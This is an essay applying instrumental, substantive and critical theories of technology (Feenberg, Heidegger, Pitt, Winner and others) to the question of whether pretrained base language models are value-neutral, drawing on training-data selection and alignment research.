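# Are pretrained base models neutral tools? Instrumental and substantive theories of technology applied to language models

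## What is a base model, and what do the two theories of technology say?

A base model is a large language model that developers have trained to predict text but have not yet turned into an assistant. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as base models. Developers first train a neural network on trillions of words from web pages, books, papers and computer code. They then train it again, usually on far less material, to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. People prepare this later material with explicit aims, which makes it plausible that a chatbot's values come from the second stage and that the base model is a neutral tool. The opposing view is that a base model already carries values, which come from the text it learned from, the way engineers selected that text, or what the finished model makes easy to do.

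Philosophers debated whether machines are neutral tools long before language models existed. Instrumental theory is the view that technology is a neutral means and that values lie in the ends people use it for. Substantive theory is the view that technology is a cultural force that reshapes life regardless of those ends. What either view implies about base models depends partly on how developers make them.

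### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that come next in the training text. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. The training objective does not refer to truth, helpfulness or a user. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, could produce untruthful or toxic text partly because it was trained to predict internet text rather than to safely do what the user wants.

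*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and moves on to a senator from Arizona, as if the prompt had opened a list of office-holders. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later training, names Bush in a full sentence, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

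Lambert calls the base model a glorified autocomplete, which fairly describes its behaviour but explains little about what good prediction requires. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that to continue a worked multiplication correctly, a model needs something that does the job of the multiplication algorithm. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed a story in which Linda hopes that her former colleague David will recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. Producing that plot requires some model of what each character wants and believes. *The Persona Selection Model* uses the word "persona" for the characters, real or fictional, that a language model learns to simulate in this way.

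### Choosing the text

Developers select a base model's training text rather than taking a plain sample of what people have written. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this selection unusually fully, because the team's employer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data along with its models. The team had a pool of about 9 trillion tokens and wanted a training set of about 6 trillion. To choose the proportions, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures, scored each on a set of test tasks, fitted a regression from mixture to score, and solved for the mixture with the best predicted average. For web pages, which they had sorted into 24 topics, this greatly increased the share of science, mathematics, technology and software development. They also repeated the better pages within each topic. In their example, they drop the bottom 40% of pages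 and include the top 5% seven times.

When the team switched to tests that stressed question answering, mathematics or coding, the recommended mixture for the corpus changed to match. They always judged mixtures by capability and did not set out to promote a moral or political outlook, but someone had to decide what the model should be good at before the procedure could run.

Midtraining follows pretraining and is a late stage of text prediction on selected data. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, heavy on mathematics and code. About 6% of the tokens were instructions paired with responses, and about 8% were "thinking traces", the step-by-step reasoning that assistants now produce before they answer. Ettinger and colleagues included both to prepare the model for later training. A further stage of training on long documents completed the base model.

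A current base model may already have trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, some of it from other developers' models. The Olmo 3 midtraining data, for example, include reasoning traces from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. This complicates any claim that values come only from fine-tuning, because a leaning in such a base model could come from another model's fine-tuning, through that model's output in the training data. Older base models, trained before assistant output became common on the web, are less affected.

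### Post-training

Post-training, or fine-tuning in the broad sense, turns the base model into an assistant. It usually combines several methods.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to predict those answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the training text now consists of demonstrations.

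Preference optimisation starts from comparisons. A person, or increasingly another AI model, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the classic version, developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). They fit the scores so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. Since a model can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, the objective includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it stood before this step:

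average reward − β · (divergence from the reference model)

The larger β is, the closer the new model stays to the old one. Lambert describes a popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and directly raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, developers can also skip human preferences and reward the model whenever its answer is right or its code passes the tests.

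OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT made it standard to fine-tune a language model on demonstrations, train a reward model, and then apply reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred the outputs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. OpenAI acknowledged that the training reflected the preferences of the labellers and the researchers who instructed them, and less directly those of the company's customers.

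At that time post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and OpenAI described it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. Post-training has since grown. Lambert reports that the longest reinforcement-learning run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 took about 28 days on 224 GPUs. This one step of post-training used roughly a seventh as much GPU time as training the base model, based on figures from Ettinger and colleagues.

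A base model can act as a kind of assistant without post-training. Marks and colleagues describe an early method in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question and had a base model continue the transcript. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model still predicts text, but after those samples the most probable continuation is a helpful reply.

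### Instrumental theory

Andrew Feenberg, in *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), divided the established views of technology into instrumental and substantive theories, a distinction he took from the philosopher Albert Borgmann. He regards the instrumental one as common sense, and as the working assumption of modern governments and policy analysts. Its central idea is that technologies are tools, ready to serve whatever purposes their users have. Feenberg finds four different thoughts in the claim that such tools are neutral:

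- A tool is indifferent to ends. Its connection with the values that people use it to serve is contingent.
- It is indifferent to politics. A hammer or a steam turbine is useful under capitalism and under socialism, and only cost seems to hinder its transfer from one to the other. Legal and religious institutions don't travel so easily.
- It has a universal rationality. Technology rests on causal propositions that people can verify, and if these are true in one society they are true in all of them.
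- It answers to a single standard, efficiency. People can say that a technology raises productivity in different countries and different eras and mean the same thing each time.

On the instrumental theory, a society can restrict or forgo a technology out of respect for religion or the environment, but it loses efficiency by doing so. Feenberg summarizes the theory as holding that values can limit the technical sphere from outside but cannot transform it.

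The four thoughts do not fit a base model equally well. Indifference to ends looks plausible at first sight, since the same model will continue a sermon or a satire of one. Universal rationality fits less easily. A turbine works everywhere because steam behaves the same way everywhere, whereas a base model has learned the regularities of a particular body of writing, which include customs and opinions as well as physics. The Olmo 3 team did have a single standard, average prediction error on their test tasks, but it became a standard only once they had picked the tasks. An instrumentalist can accept all this and still hold that the finished model is only a means. However, defending neutrality in one of these senses does not defend it in the other three.

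### Substantive theory

The best-known substantive theorists are the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1964) uses "technique" to mean every standardised procedure that people adopt in pursuit of the one best method, in offices, schools and propaganda as much as in factories. He argues that technique has become autonomous. Humans built it as a buffer between themselves and nature, but they now live inside it, under a new kind of necessity. As the means multiply, people lose sight of the ends, and Ellul thinks that even comfort and rising living standards no longer seem to be the purpose. He calls it vanity to pretend that anyone can check or guide the process.

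In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger accepts the instrumentalist definition of technology as a means to human ends. He calls it "uncannily correct" and says it covers a jet aircraft as well as a hand tool. But he thinks it misses the essence of technology, which is a way in which things show up for people. An old wooden bridge joins the banks of the Rhine and leaves the river as it was, whereas a hydroelectric plant makes the river into a supplier of water power. Under modern technology, everything tends to appear this way, as "standing-reserve", or stock kept ready for further use. Heidegger argues that people are most blind to this when they think of technology as neutral.

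Feenberg also gives an everyday example, the replacement of the family dinner by fast food. Instrumentalists who defend fast food as a nourishing meal with less trouble already assume that eating is the intake of calories and that the ritual of gathering the family each evening is optional. They can call the change progress only by judging it on efficiency, which is itself a modern standard. The example is weak evidence about families, since Feenberg relies on a correlation and says that nobody claims fast food caused the decline of the traditional family. It better illustrates the kind of change that interests substantive theorists, where people choose a means and, without intending to, also choose how to live.

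Feenberg's 2003 lecture *What Is Philosophy of Technology?* makes the difference between the two theories more exact by comparing technology with money and religion. Efficiency is a formal value, which means it can serve many conceptions of the good life. A substantive value commits its holder to one conception and excludes others. Money, at least on the surface, has only formal value, because people with opposed ways of life can all spend it, while a religion has substantive value. Instrumentalists think technology resembles money, and substantivists think it resembles religion.

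### Feenberg's objection, and his alternative

Feenberg accuses both instrumental and substantive theorists of a "take it or leave it" attitude toward technology, because neither group addresses how to build it differently. If technology is a neutral instrument, its design is not a political matter, and people can argue only about how widely to apply it. If it is the vehicle of a culture of domination, they can only continue toward dystopia or retreat to a simpler life.

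Feenberg supports this with two historical cases. From the late nineteenth century to the Second World War, Japan imported Western technology to protect its own traditions. The Soviet Union imported it to build a new culture. Both states treated the technology as a neutral tool, and both, in Feenberg's telling, converged on the civilisation they had hoped to keep at a distance. Two cases cannot settle the question, and Feenberg concedes that they do not entirely refute instrumental theory, since people may simply have preferred well-being to ideology. The charge of fatalism is better supported against Ellul, given what he says about checking and guiding, than against Heidegger, and some of Heidegger's defenders reject it. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg also objects that Heidegger's argument is too abstract to distinguish electricity from atom bombs.

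The 2003 lecture arranges the positions by two questions, whether technology carries values and whether people control its development.

| | Technology follows its own course | People can steer its development |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is neutral | Determinism | Instrumental theory |
| Technology carries values | Substantive theory | Critical theory |

Determinists, in this scheme, think that technical progress shapes society but serves basic human needs. Feenberg's own critical theory of technology takes the remaining position. He shares with Ellul and Heidegger the belief that technologies carry values, and with the instrumentalists the belief that people can do something about it. He sees these values as more specific than efficiency or control. They belong to particular groups, above all elites, and enter procedures and machines at the design stage, before anyone gives the machine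 a task. Engineers can organise production around assembly lines or work teams, and can design computers to tighten control or widen communication. Feenberg calls technology "ambivalent" rather than neutral because its designers make some of the choices of values that a neutral technology would leave to its users, and other designers could choose differently. He has since developed the position under the name critical constructivism.

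Base models give this third view an obvious starting point, since a team that sets the proportions of a training corpus is making design decisions in Feenberg's sense. Those decisions don't necessarily build anyone's social values into the model. That depends on whether a different mixture would have produced a model that behaves differently in ways people care about, which experiments can test.

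### Four things that "the model has values" can mean

Much of the disagreement over base models comes from the phrase "has values", which can mean at least four things. The division below is provisional and doesn't come from Feenberg or the machine-learning researchers above.

Someone who says a base model has values may mean that it represents them, in that it has learned what people care about well enough to predict what they will say and do. The story of Linda and David is strong evidence of this. It is also compatible with instrumental theory, just as a library can hold books by authors with conflicting values and still be neutral.

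Or the claim may be that the model's output tilts systematically one way when the prompt does not settle the matter. Suppose that a prompt introduces a surgeon and the next word has to be "he" or "she". The model will favour one word or give both equal probability, and a program that samples from those probabilities will pick one. Since a base model cannot leave the question blank, the dispute is over which baseline to measure the tilt against. The baseline could be equal shares, the actual proportion of women among surgeons, or the proportion in the training text, and a model can match one of these while missing the other two.

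The claim that a model's use favours some outcomes is about the world outside the model. If a model makes persuasive letters almost free to write, whoever gains from sending a million of them gains from the model, even if its text has no slant. Researchers have to study users, institutions and markets to establish this kind of claim, because sampling more text from the model isn't enough.

Finally, someone may mean that the model has its own preferences, which persist across prompts and characters and steer what it produces. This is by far the most demanding of the four meanings. When a base model writes David's lines, the ambition belongs to David. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to talk about such a character's goals and values, but warn that it may be fraught to talk this way about the model that generates him. They describe two extreme views. In one, the language model is an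 alien agent that plays its characters for its own inscrutable reasons. In the other, it is more like an operating system that runs a simulation and has no goals of its own. They leave open how much agency, if any, lies outside the character.

Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another. A model's leaning may reflect only word frequencies in the corpus, not a preference. A leaning also doesn't refute the instrumental theory by itself, since a ruler with a misprinted scale is still a tool, and its owner can correct for the error or buy a better one. Critical theorists would want to know who built the model and whether its leaning serves their interests.

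Substantive theory needs a different kind of evidence, because in Feenberg's sense it concerns what a technology does to a way of life. A burger chain could displace the family dinner whether its menu favoured beef or was perfectly balanced, so a survey of the menu would reveal very little about the dinner. Similarly, a base model's left or right lean on a political questionnaire, which its developers might remove with different data, neither confirms nor refutes Ellul's thesis. The thesis would gain support if people who rely on such models came to write, learn and make decisions differently, whatever they used the models for and whichever way the models leaned.

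## Why might a base model be a neutral tool?

People who call technology neutral usually treat the point as obvious, but the philosopher Joseph Pitt argues for it explicitly in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014). The neutrality thesis he defends is that artifacts are in themselves neither good nor bad, morally or politically. Pitt wrote about guns, roads and a football stadium, but much of what he says also applies to base models.

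### Pitt's argument

Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, by a person or a group, that motivates what they do. On this definition values belong to agents, since a bridge doesn't endorse anything. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, rejects Pitt's argument but reconstructs it clearly:

1. An artifact contains values in a non-trivial sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the artifact.
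2. People cannot identify values empirically from artifacts.
3. Therefore artifacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt supports premise 2 by asking where the value is in a drawing of one of the low overpasses on Long Island. According to the political theorist Langdon Winner, the planner Robert Moses designed these overpasses to keep out buses and their Black passengers, though historians dispute the story. The height of the overpass is one of many figures in the drawing, and Pitt sees no principled way to call it a human value while calling another figure, such as the depth of the roadbed, a measurement.

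He adds that the same object serves people with different ends. Virginia Tech's football stadium represents prestige to the university's president, a step toward a professional career to the players, and all that is good about the university to students. If the stadium contains values, it is unclear whose values they are.

Pitt uses the words "trivial sense" in the conclusion because he accepts that technology reflects people's choices. For example, engineers who choose between a proven way of casting a concrete ceiling and a cheaper, less certain one have to weigh safety against cost, and the ceiling reflects their choice. Pitt thinks the same is true of every other human decision, so it isn't special to technology.

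Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out that Pitt claims artifacts *cannot* embody moral values. A single counterexample would therefore refute his thesis, and critics have proposed many, from sea dikes to gas chambers. But refuting the general thesis would not settle whether base models are neutral, because someone can agree that a gas chamber embodies an evil value and still think that a base model is as neutral as a hammer.

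### The same argument for base models

A defender of base models could adapt Pitt's reasoning as follows:

1. Values belong to agents, who endorse things and act on their endorsements.
2. A base model consists of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody can point to the weights that are a value.
3. Training rewards only predictive accuracy. The same rule raises the probability of the next word in a sermon and the next word in a racist tirade.
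4. The finished weights will continue either text, so the end comes from whoever writes the prompt.
5. Therefore any values in the output belong to the people who wrote the training text and the prompt, not to the model.

Defenders of this argument accept that a base model represents values in great detail, but they deny that representing a value amounts to holding it. Some would add that the model only simulates the authors it learned from.

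Good experimental evidence supports the claim that one set of weights can serve opposed ends. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) tested how much a base model knows about the values of particular groups, such as Jordanians or US Republicans. For each group, they started with random answers to a set of survey questions. A search program then kept changing the answers, looking for the set in which the base model, Llama 3.1 70B, could best predict each answer from all the others. No human told the program what the group believed. The researchers gave the resulting questions and answers to a chat model as examples and had it predict the group's views on new questions.

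With these inferred examples, the chat model picked the group's most common answer 71.7% of the time on a survey that covers many countries, compared with 71.2% when the examples were real survey results. On a survey of American Democrats, Republicans and Independents, it did so 81.9% of the time with inferred examples and 81.0% with real ones. When the researchers used examples that had the same share of correct answers but were less coherent with one another, accuracy on both surveys dropped by about eight points. This suggests that the base model has learned how a group's opinions relate to one another, as well as separate facts about them.

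### Does range amount to neutrality?

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) go further in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, using a theory of meaning to argue that a base model contains something close to the whole range of human values. In their view, a concept such as fairness gets its content from everything people connect with it, including impartiality, the link between effort and reward, and the occasions on which a child says "That's unfair!" A model that learns these connections from a large enough body of text has grasped fairness "in concept", including people's disagreements about it. Fine-tuning, they think, then removes most of the moral systems the model has learned and leaves the values of the people who did the tuning.

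This argument is philosophical, but some evidence suggests that fine-tuning narrows the range. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models with people on large social surveys, using about 150,000 model queries, and found that advanced models converge on a concentrated, idealised core of values. It attributes this to current alignment practices, though convergence among advanced models is only indirect evidence about what their base models contained. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), cited by Mahbub and colleagues, made a more direct comparison and found that base models reflected human values across countries better than post-trained models did.

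Even if the range is this wide, the model might not be neutral. Sampling from a base model with a vague prompt is a bit like taking a book at random from a library with a thousand copies of one scripture and one copy of another. The library holds both, but the reader will almost always get the first.

The argument from range also changes the neutrality thesis. Pitt holds that artifacts contain no values, but Pock and colleagues hold that an untuned model is full of them, and they deny that developers are aligning "amoral" models with human values. Their position is closer to a weaker thesis that Heyndels mentions, on which artifacts do embody values, but always conflicting ones that cancel out. Heyndels doubts that such a "calculus of values" makes sense, and training a model to predict text doesn't guarantee that its values will cancel out. Pock and colleagues don't expect them to. They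 call the society that the text records unfair and unjust, and they note that cultures with strong oral traditions get lost because little of what they say reaches the training data.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a different problem: knowledge and values may be inseparable. A model that learns to mimic human argument also learns the implicit values of the people arguing, so values guide its responses even when the user has not mentioned any. Part of this argument fits assistants better than base models, since it assumes that a model selects answers likely to satisfy its users, but the basic point applies to both. A historian writing about India in 1857 has to call the events a mutiny, an uprising or a war of independence, and a model that continues the history has to produce one of those words. A defender of neutrality can reply that the judgment in the word belongs to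 past authors. That is a fair reply about who holds the value, but the user still gets a judgment they did not ask for.

### Can anyone find values in an artifact?

Miller attacks both of Pitt's premises. One is that people must be able to identify a value, and Miller objects that something can be present without anyone recognising it. A blind admirer of archery may care deeply about excellence in the sport but be unable to recognise it in an archer. Values in technology may even work better when they go unnoticed. For example, city benches with bars between the seats keep homeless people from sleeping on them, and most passers-by never think about the bars.

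Heyndels thinks this objection fails. The blind admirer might recognise a good archer by the way the archer talks, or by the time each shot takes. More importantly, "identifiable" has to mean identifiable by someone with suitable skills, so values that are hard to find don't refute the claim that values must be identifiable. For example, a programmer could tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts the owner's posts, even though someone who can't program could not.

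Pitt's challenge to point at the value is a poor test of a base model, because someone looking at a list of a trained network's weights can see very little about the network, not even that it can multiply. A fair test is whether suitable experiments can identify a value.

Miller then describes several ways to identify values:

- **Design documents.** The designers of a computer game for teaching girls to program wrote down autonomy and gender equity as guiding values.
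- **Unintended results.** An HP camera tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's, and early colour film captured light skin much better than dark skin. Miller thinks that such failures can reveal what the makers tacitly assumed about their customers.
- **Reasons for a feature.** Miller proposes a "Values-Principle". If a function is value-laden, an artifact needs certain physical features to perform it effectively, and there is no other reasonable justification for those features, then the artifact embodies the value.

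Heyndels offers defenders of neutrality a reply to Miller's appeal to documents and messages. A road sign that warns of danger carries a message about safety, but people put the message there, and the metal itself is neutral. Miller answers that the message and the material aren't easy to separate, since an unreadable sign would not make anyone safer. Heyndels replies that a defender can accept this, because a material can be neutral even if some messages need it.

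This reply is less useful for base models than it looks. The nearest thing to a blank sign is the network before training, when its weights are random and it produces gibberish. Training on text turns it into a base model, which is more like a sign that already has lettering on it. The defender can reasonably say that the network's architecture is neutral with respect to content, but this is harder to say of the trained weights, because without the text's effects on them there would be no base model.

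The Values-Principle does not show that Olmo 3's proportions of science, code and other web text embody a moral value, because the Allen Institute's team had another reasonable justification for choosing them, which was to raise scores on capability tests. The principle would apply more readily to a filter that removes hateful pages, if the developers' only reason for it was to prevent hateful output. But Miller offers the principle only as a sufficient condition, so a model that does not meet it may still embody values in some other way.

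Heyndels's own, more basic objection is that Pitt looks for values among bricks and pavement because he treats artifacts as mere physical objects. A hammer can be a bad hammer, but a description of its mass and shape leaves that out. A proper description of an artifact has to include its function, meaning what it is for or what it contributes to. People can investigate functions empirically. Historians use archives to establish what a designer intended, and sociologists find functions that nobody intended, such as a totem pole's role in strengthening a tribe's identity.

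Heyndels then argues that an artifact embodies a moral value if its designers intended a morally good or bad function and most of its actual uses fit that intention. Sea dikes, for example, were built to protect people from floods, and they do protect them. If later uses depart from the designer's purpose, the embodied value can change. An artifact can also go against a value without anyone intending it, as the HP camera goes against fairness by adding to existing inequalities.

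Unlike a sea dike, a base model has no intended purpose that is clearly good or bad. Its makers intend it to predict text and, in most cases, to serve as raw material for an assistant. Its uses are also too varied to share one moral aim. Heyndels argues convincingly against Pitt's general thesis, but his standard therefore does not easily show that base models embody a value through their intended function. Their unintended functions are more likely to embody one, and finding those requires evidence about how people use the models.

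Pitt could also point out that Heyndels traces embodied values back to human intentions or to culpable ignorance, which may leave nothing to disagree about. Miller answers that artifacts last. If Winner's story is right, the overpasses kept buses off the parkways long after attitudes to segregation had changed. Developers replace base models much sooner than cities replace bridges, which weakens the comparison. But text that one model generates can end up in the training data of the next, so a tendency may outlast the model it came from.

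### Accuracy on which text?

The claim that training rewards only predictive accuracy is the most distinctive part of the case for base models. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) offers a way to test it. An algorithm built to pursue some aim counts as neutral only if no other values influence its output. Search engines fail this test because their aim is relevance, which has several dimensions. One page about hurricanes may be more detailed while another covers a more famous storm. The concept of relevance doesn't determine whether detail or fame matters more, so ranking the pages requires some other value.

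Predictive accuracy looks like a better candidate, since it is a single number. But the formula for it includes a corpus, D:

loss(p, D) = − average of log p(x) over texts x in D = H(D) + KL(D ‖ p)

H(D) measures how unpredictable the corpus is, and no model can reduce it. KL(D ‖ p) measures how far the model's probabilities p are from the proportions in the corpus, and is zero only when the two match. A perfectly accurate model therefore reproduces the proportions of whatever text its developers chose.

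Suppose, for example, that 80% of the accounts of 1857 in corpus A say "mutiny" and 20% say "uprising", while in corpus B the shares are 30% and 70%. Two models each learn one corpus perfectly. Their average losses on that word, where lower is better, are:

| | Tested on corpus A | Tested on corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on A | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| Model trained on B | 1.03 | 0.61 |

Each model is most accurate on its own corpus, so aiming for accuracy doesn't determine which corpus to use. Real base models behave roughly as this example suggests. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they are somewhat aligned with the distribution of opinions in their pretraining data.

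The defender might propose a random sample of everything people have written. An example from Phillips-Brown shows why this doesn't help. A newspaper can interview only one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, and picks at random. If it draws from all six, a Republican is twice as likely to be chosen as a Democrat, but if it draws a party first and then a candidate from that party, each Democrat has twice the chance of each Republican. The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both. A developer faces the same choice between sampling by page, by author or by language, and prolific authors and widely written languages make up much more of the sample under some of these schemes than others.

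A developer can still be neutral in what Phillips-Brown calls a local sense, by keeping one kind of value, such as political values, out of its decisions. This matters because it means nobody tried to favour a party, but some complaints remain. A small party might rank low in search results because the engine gives a lot of weight to how well known things are. The party can object that a different weighting would have reflected relevance equally well without hurting the party. Communities whose writing makes up a small share of a training corpus can object to a base model on the same grounds.

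Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that values are part of machine-learning design itself, not only of the data and the decisions people base on the output. She starts from the premise that data never fully determine what to infer from them, so something else must guide the inference. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks this doesn't show that values are needed. A factual belief about the subject may guide the inference instead, and a general rule for learning from evidence can be justified without appealing to ethics or politics.

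Sterkenburg does not conclude that machine learning is value-free. He gives the example of a 1989 neural network that learned to read handwritten digits from mail that passed through Buffalo, New York. Someone had to judge that those envelopes were representative enough, and the network made errors on styles of handwriting missing from the training set. On this account, the case for neutrality is strongest for the learning rule and much weaker for the model produced by applying that rule to a particular set of texts.

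### Many ends, but not equally well

The other weak point in the parallel is the inference that a model is neutral between opposed ends because it serves both. *On Guns and other Devices*, a page on Feenberg's university website, describes the gun lobby as holding that guns are "equally useful to defend and to take life". But a tool can serve two opposed purposes without being equally useful for both.

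Mahbub and colleagues' results are uneven in this way. Their method greatly improved accuracy for Turkey and Jordan, produced no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and reduced accuracy for Brazil. In the American survey, accuracy improved for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents. These figures measure improvement over the same chat model without examples, so a small gain could also mean that the model's predictions were already good. The researchers' explanation is that the method helps least for groups that are underrepresented in the pretraining data. For such groups, they found it useful to collect real human answers to the questions where the model's predictions were least certain.

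It is also easy to overestimate how well a prompt works, because a model can change its answers a great deal without getting any closer to the group in question. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that separates the two:

Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_s, P_H)

P₀ is the model's distribution of answers when the prompt doesn't mention the group, P_s is the distribution when the prompt names the group, P_H is how members of the group actually answer, and D is a measure of distance. Suppose that 40% of a group agree with some statement, while the model agrees 60% of the time by default and 10% of the time when the prompt names the group. Naming the group has moved the answer by 50 points, but the result is a stereotype, and the error has grown from 20 points to 30, so Δ is −10. To find out whether a model serves two groups equally well, one would compare their errors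 after prompting, D(P_s, P_H).

This makes it less plausible that the end comes entirely from the prompt. A user who asks for the typical view in Nigeria and gets a caricature did not choose the caricature. Defenders might reply that the user didn't know the model's limits. The philosopher David Morrow's definition of neutrality allows this reply. On his definition, a new technology is neutral if it has bad consequences only when its users have vicious preferences or when decent users act out of ignorance. But a commentary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies argues that including ignorance makes neutrality too easy to establish, and suggests counting ignorance only when the user is to blame for it. Defenders would then have to show that users should have known which groups the model portrays badly, and users often have no practical way to find out.

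## Can a base model embody values or have politics?

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements. A base model could be very political in this sense if its design gave some people power over others, even if its vocabulary were perfectly even-handed. It would not have politics in this sense merely because it used one party's vocabulary more than another's.

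Winner argues that the design of a device can settle an issue in a community, sometimes before anyone has used the device. He also makes the bolder claim that some technologies require or favour particular power relations no matter how people design them.

### Designs that settle an issue

Robert Moses's Long Island overpasses are the famous example of the modest claim. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb, while buses were twelve feet tall. In Winner's account, Moses kept poor and Black New Yorkers away from Jones Beach, his public park, by keeping buses out.

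Winner also describes how Cyrus McCormick II put new moulding machines into his Chicago reaper factory in the mid-1880s, at a cost of about $500,000. Unskilled workers could run them, but they made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and the factory gave them up after three years. By then McCormick had destroyed the skilled workers' union, which was his aim. The case shows how machines can be used to gain power, but it is weaker evidence that politics can be built into their design, since in a factory without a union the same machines would just have been a bad purchase.

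The tomato harvester is a closer parallel to a base model, because its effects on growers and workers did not depend on anyone intending them. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cuts the plants, shakes off the fruit and, in later versions, sorts it electronically. Others bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes to survive the handling. The harvester saved five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000 and suited only large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs.

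Winner reports that two critics of the harvester explicitly said its developers had no wish to concentrate the industry. He thinks neither "intended" nor "unintended" describes what happened. Agricultural research had served large growers for decades, so an improvement by its standards was likely to benefit them.

### The dispute over the bridges

Winner took the bridge story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traces Caro's version to two conversations, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a regional planner speaking almost half a century after the events. Joerges also argues that Moses did not need low bridges to keep buses out, because American parkways generally barred buses and trucks. The one exception he mentions, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, came only after heated debate. Black families could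 reach the Long Island beaches by other roads. Moses did veto a railway branch to Jones Beach, but Joerges thinks people can reasonably disagree about why.

Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied to Joerges in the same issue. Berry (2015), in a message to a mailing list for historians of computing, recalls that they printed a bus timetable at the end of their paper, and had discussed with the editor publishing it alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". A timetable shows that buses run, but not what Moses wanted in the 1920s. Woolgar and Cooper did not think the matter could be settled anyway. *Scams Cannot be Busted* (Joerges, 1999) reports that they called the story an urban legend and denied that anyone was close to establishing Moses's true intentions.

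The historian Thomas Campanella (2017), in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, compared the heights of Moses's bridges with those on other parkways. Braverman (2017), in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, reads the result as showing that Caro was probably right, since Moses's bridges average 2.73 metres, against 3.08 and 3.13 metres on two other parkways. Campanella agrees with Joerges that early parkways excluded buses, and NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* quotes him as saying that the ban was meant to preserve the look of the road and had nothing to do with race.

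A general ban on buses explains why Moses could build low, but not why he built lower than others who had the same ban. The measurements therefore give some support to the story about his motives. They give less support to the story about effects, because Winner's twelve-foot (3.66-metre) bus would not have fitted under the average bridge on any of the three parkways.

Pitt claims that artifacts *cannot* embody values. Heyndels points out that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute this claim, so it hardly matters whether Moses actually built a bridge for this purpose, as long as someone could have.

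Joerges objects more generally that the power of built things lies in the rules about who may use them and hardly ever in their shape. In his reply to Woolgar and Cooper, he doubts Winner's thesis for every technical artifact. This goes too far. Winner also mentions the buses, buildings and sidewalks that kept many disabled people out of public life, mostly through neglect, and a flight of steps stops a wheelchair without any rule. Rules are also easier to undo than shapes, since a council can repeal a bus ban in an afternoon but has to pay to rebuild a bridge. Anyone who applies Winner's thesis to base models likewise has to separate what a licence or company policy forbids from what the trained weights themselves do.

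### Technologies that favour a kind of power

In the stronger version of the bolder claim, a technology *requires* certain social conditions to work. Winner's clearest case is the atom bomb, which needs a strict and closed chain of command under any government. In the weaker version, a technology is only *strongly compatible* with certain social relations, as advocates say solar power is with local democracy. The relations may be internal to the technology, like discipline in a cotton mill, or external, in the society around it.

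Winner's most developed example is nuclear power. If the industry recycled plutonium as fuel, thieves and terrorists would have something worth stealing, and governments would have a reason to use background checks, wiretapping and informers on nuclear workers and perhaps on other citizens. Winner thinks no change to the reactors would make much difference, which separates this case from the tomato harvester. The argument is a forecast about a fuel cycle that was then only a proposal, and "requires" here means practical necessity, so anyone who can think of a workable alternative can challenge it. For base models, the obvious candidate for a similar argument is the cost of pretraining, which may favour large organisations whatever text they choose. The choice of text falls under Winner's modest claim.

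### When does an artifact embody a value?

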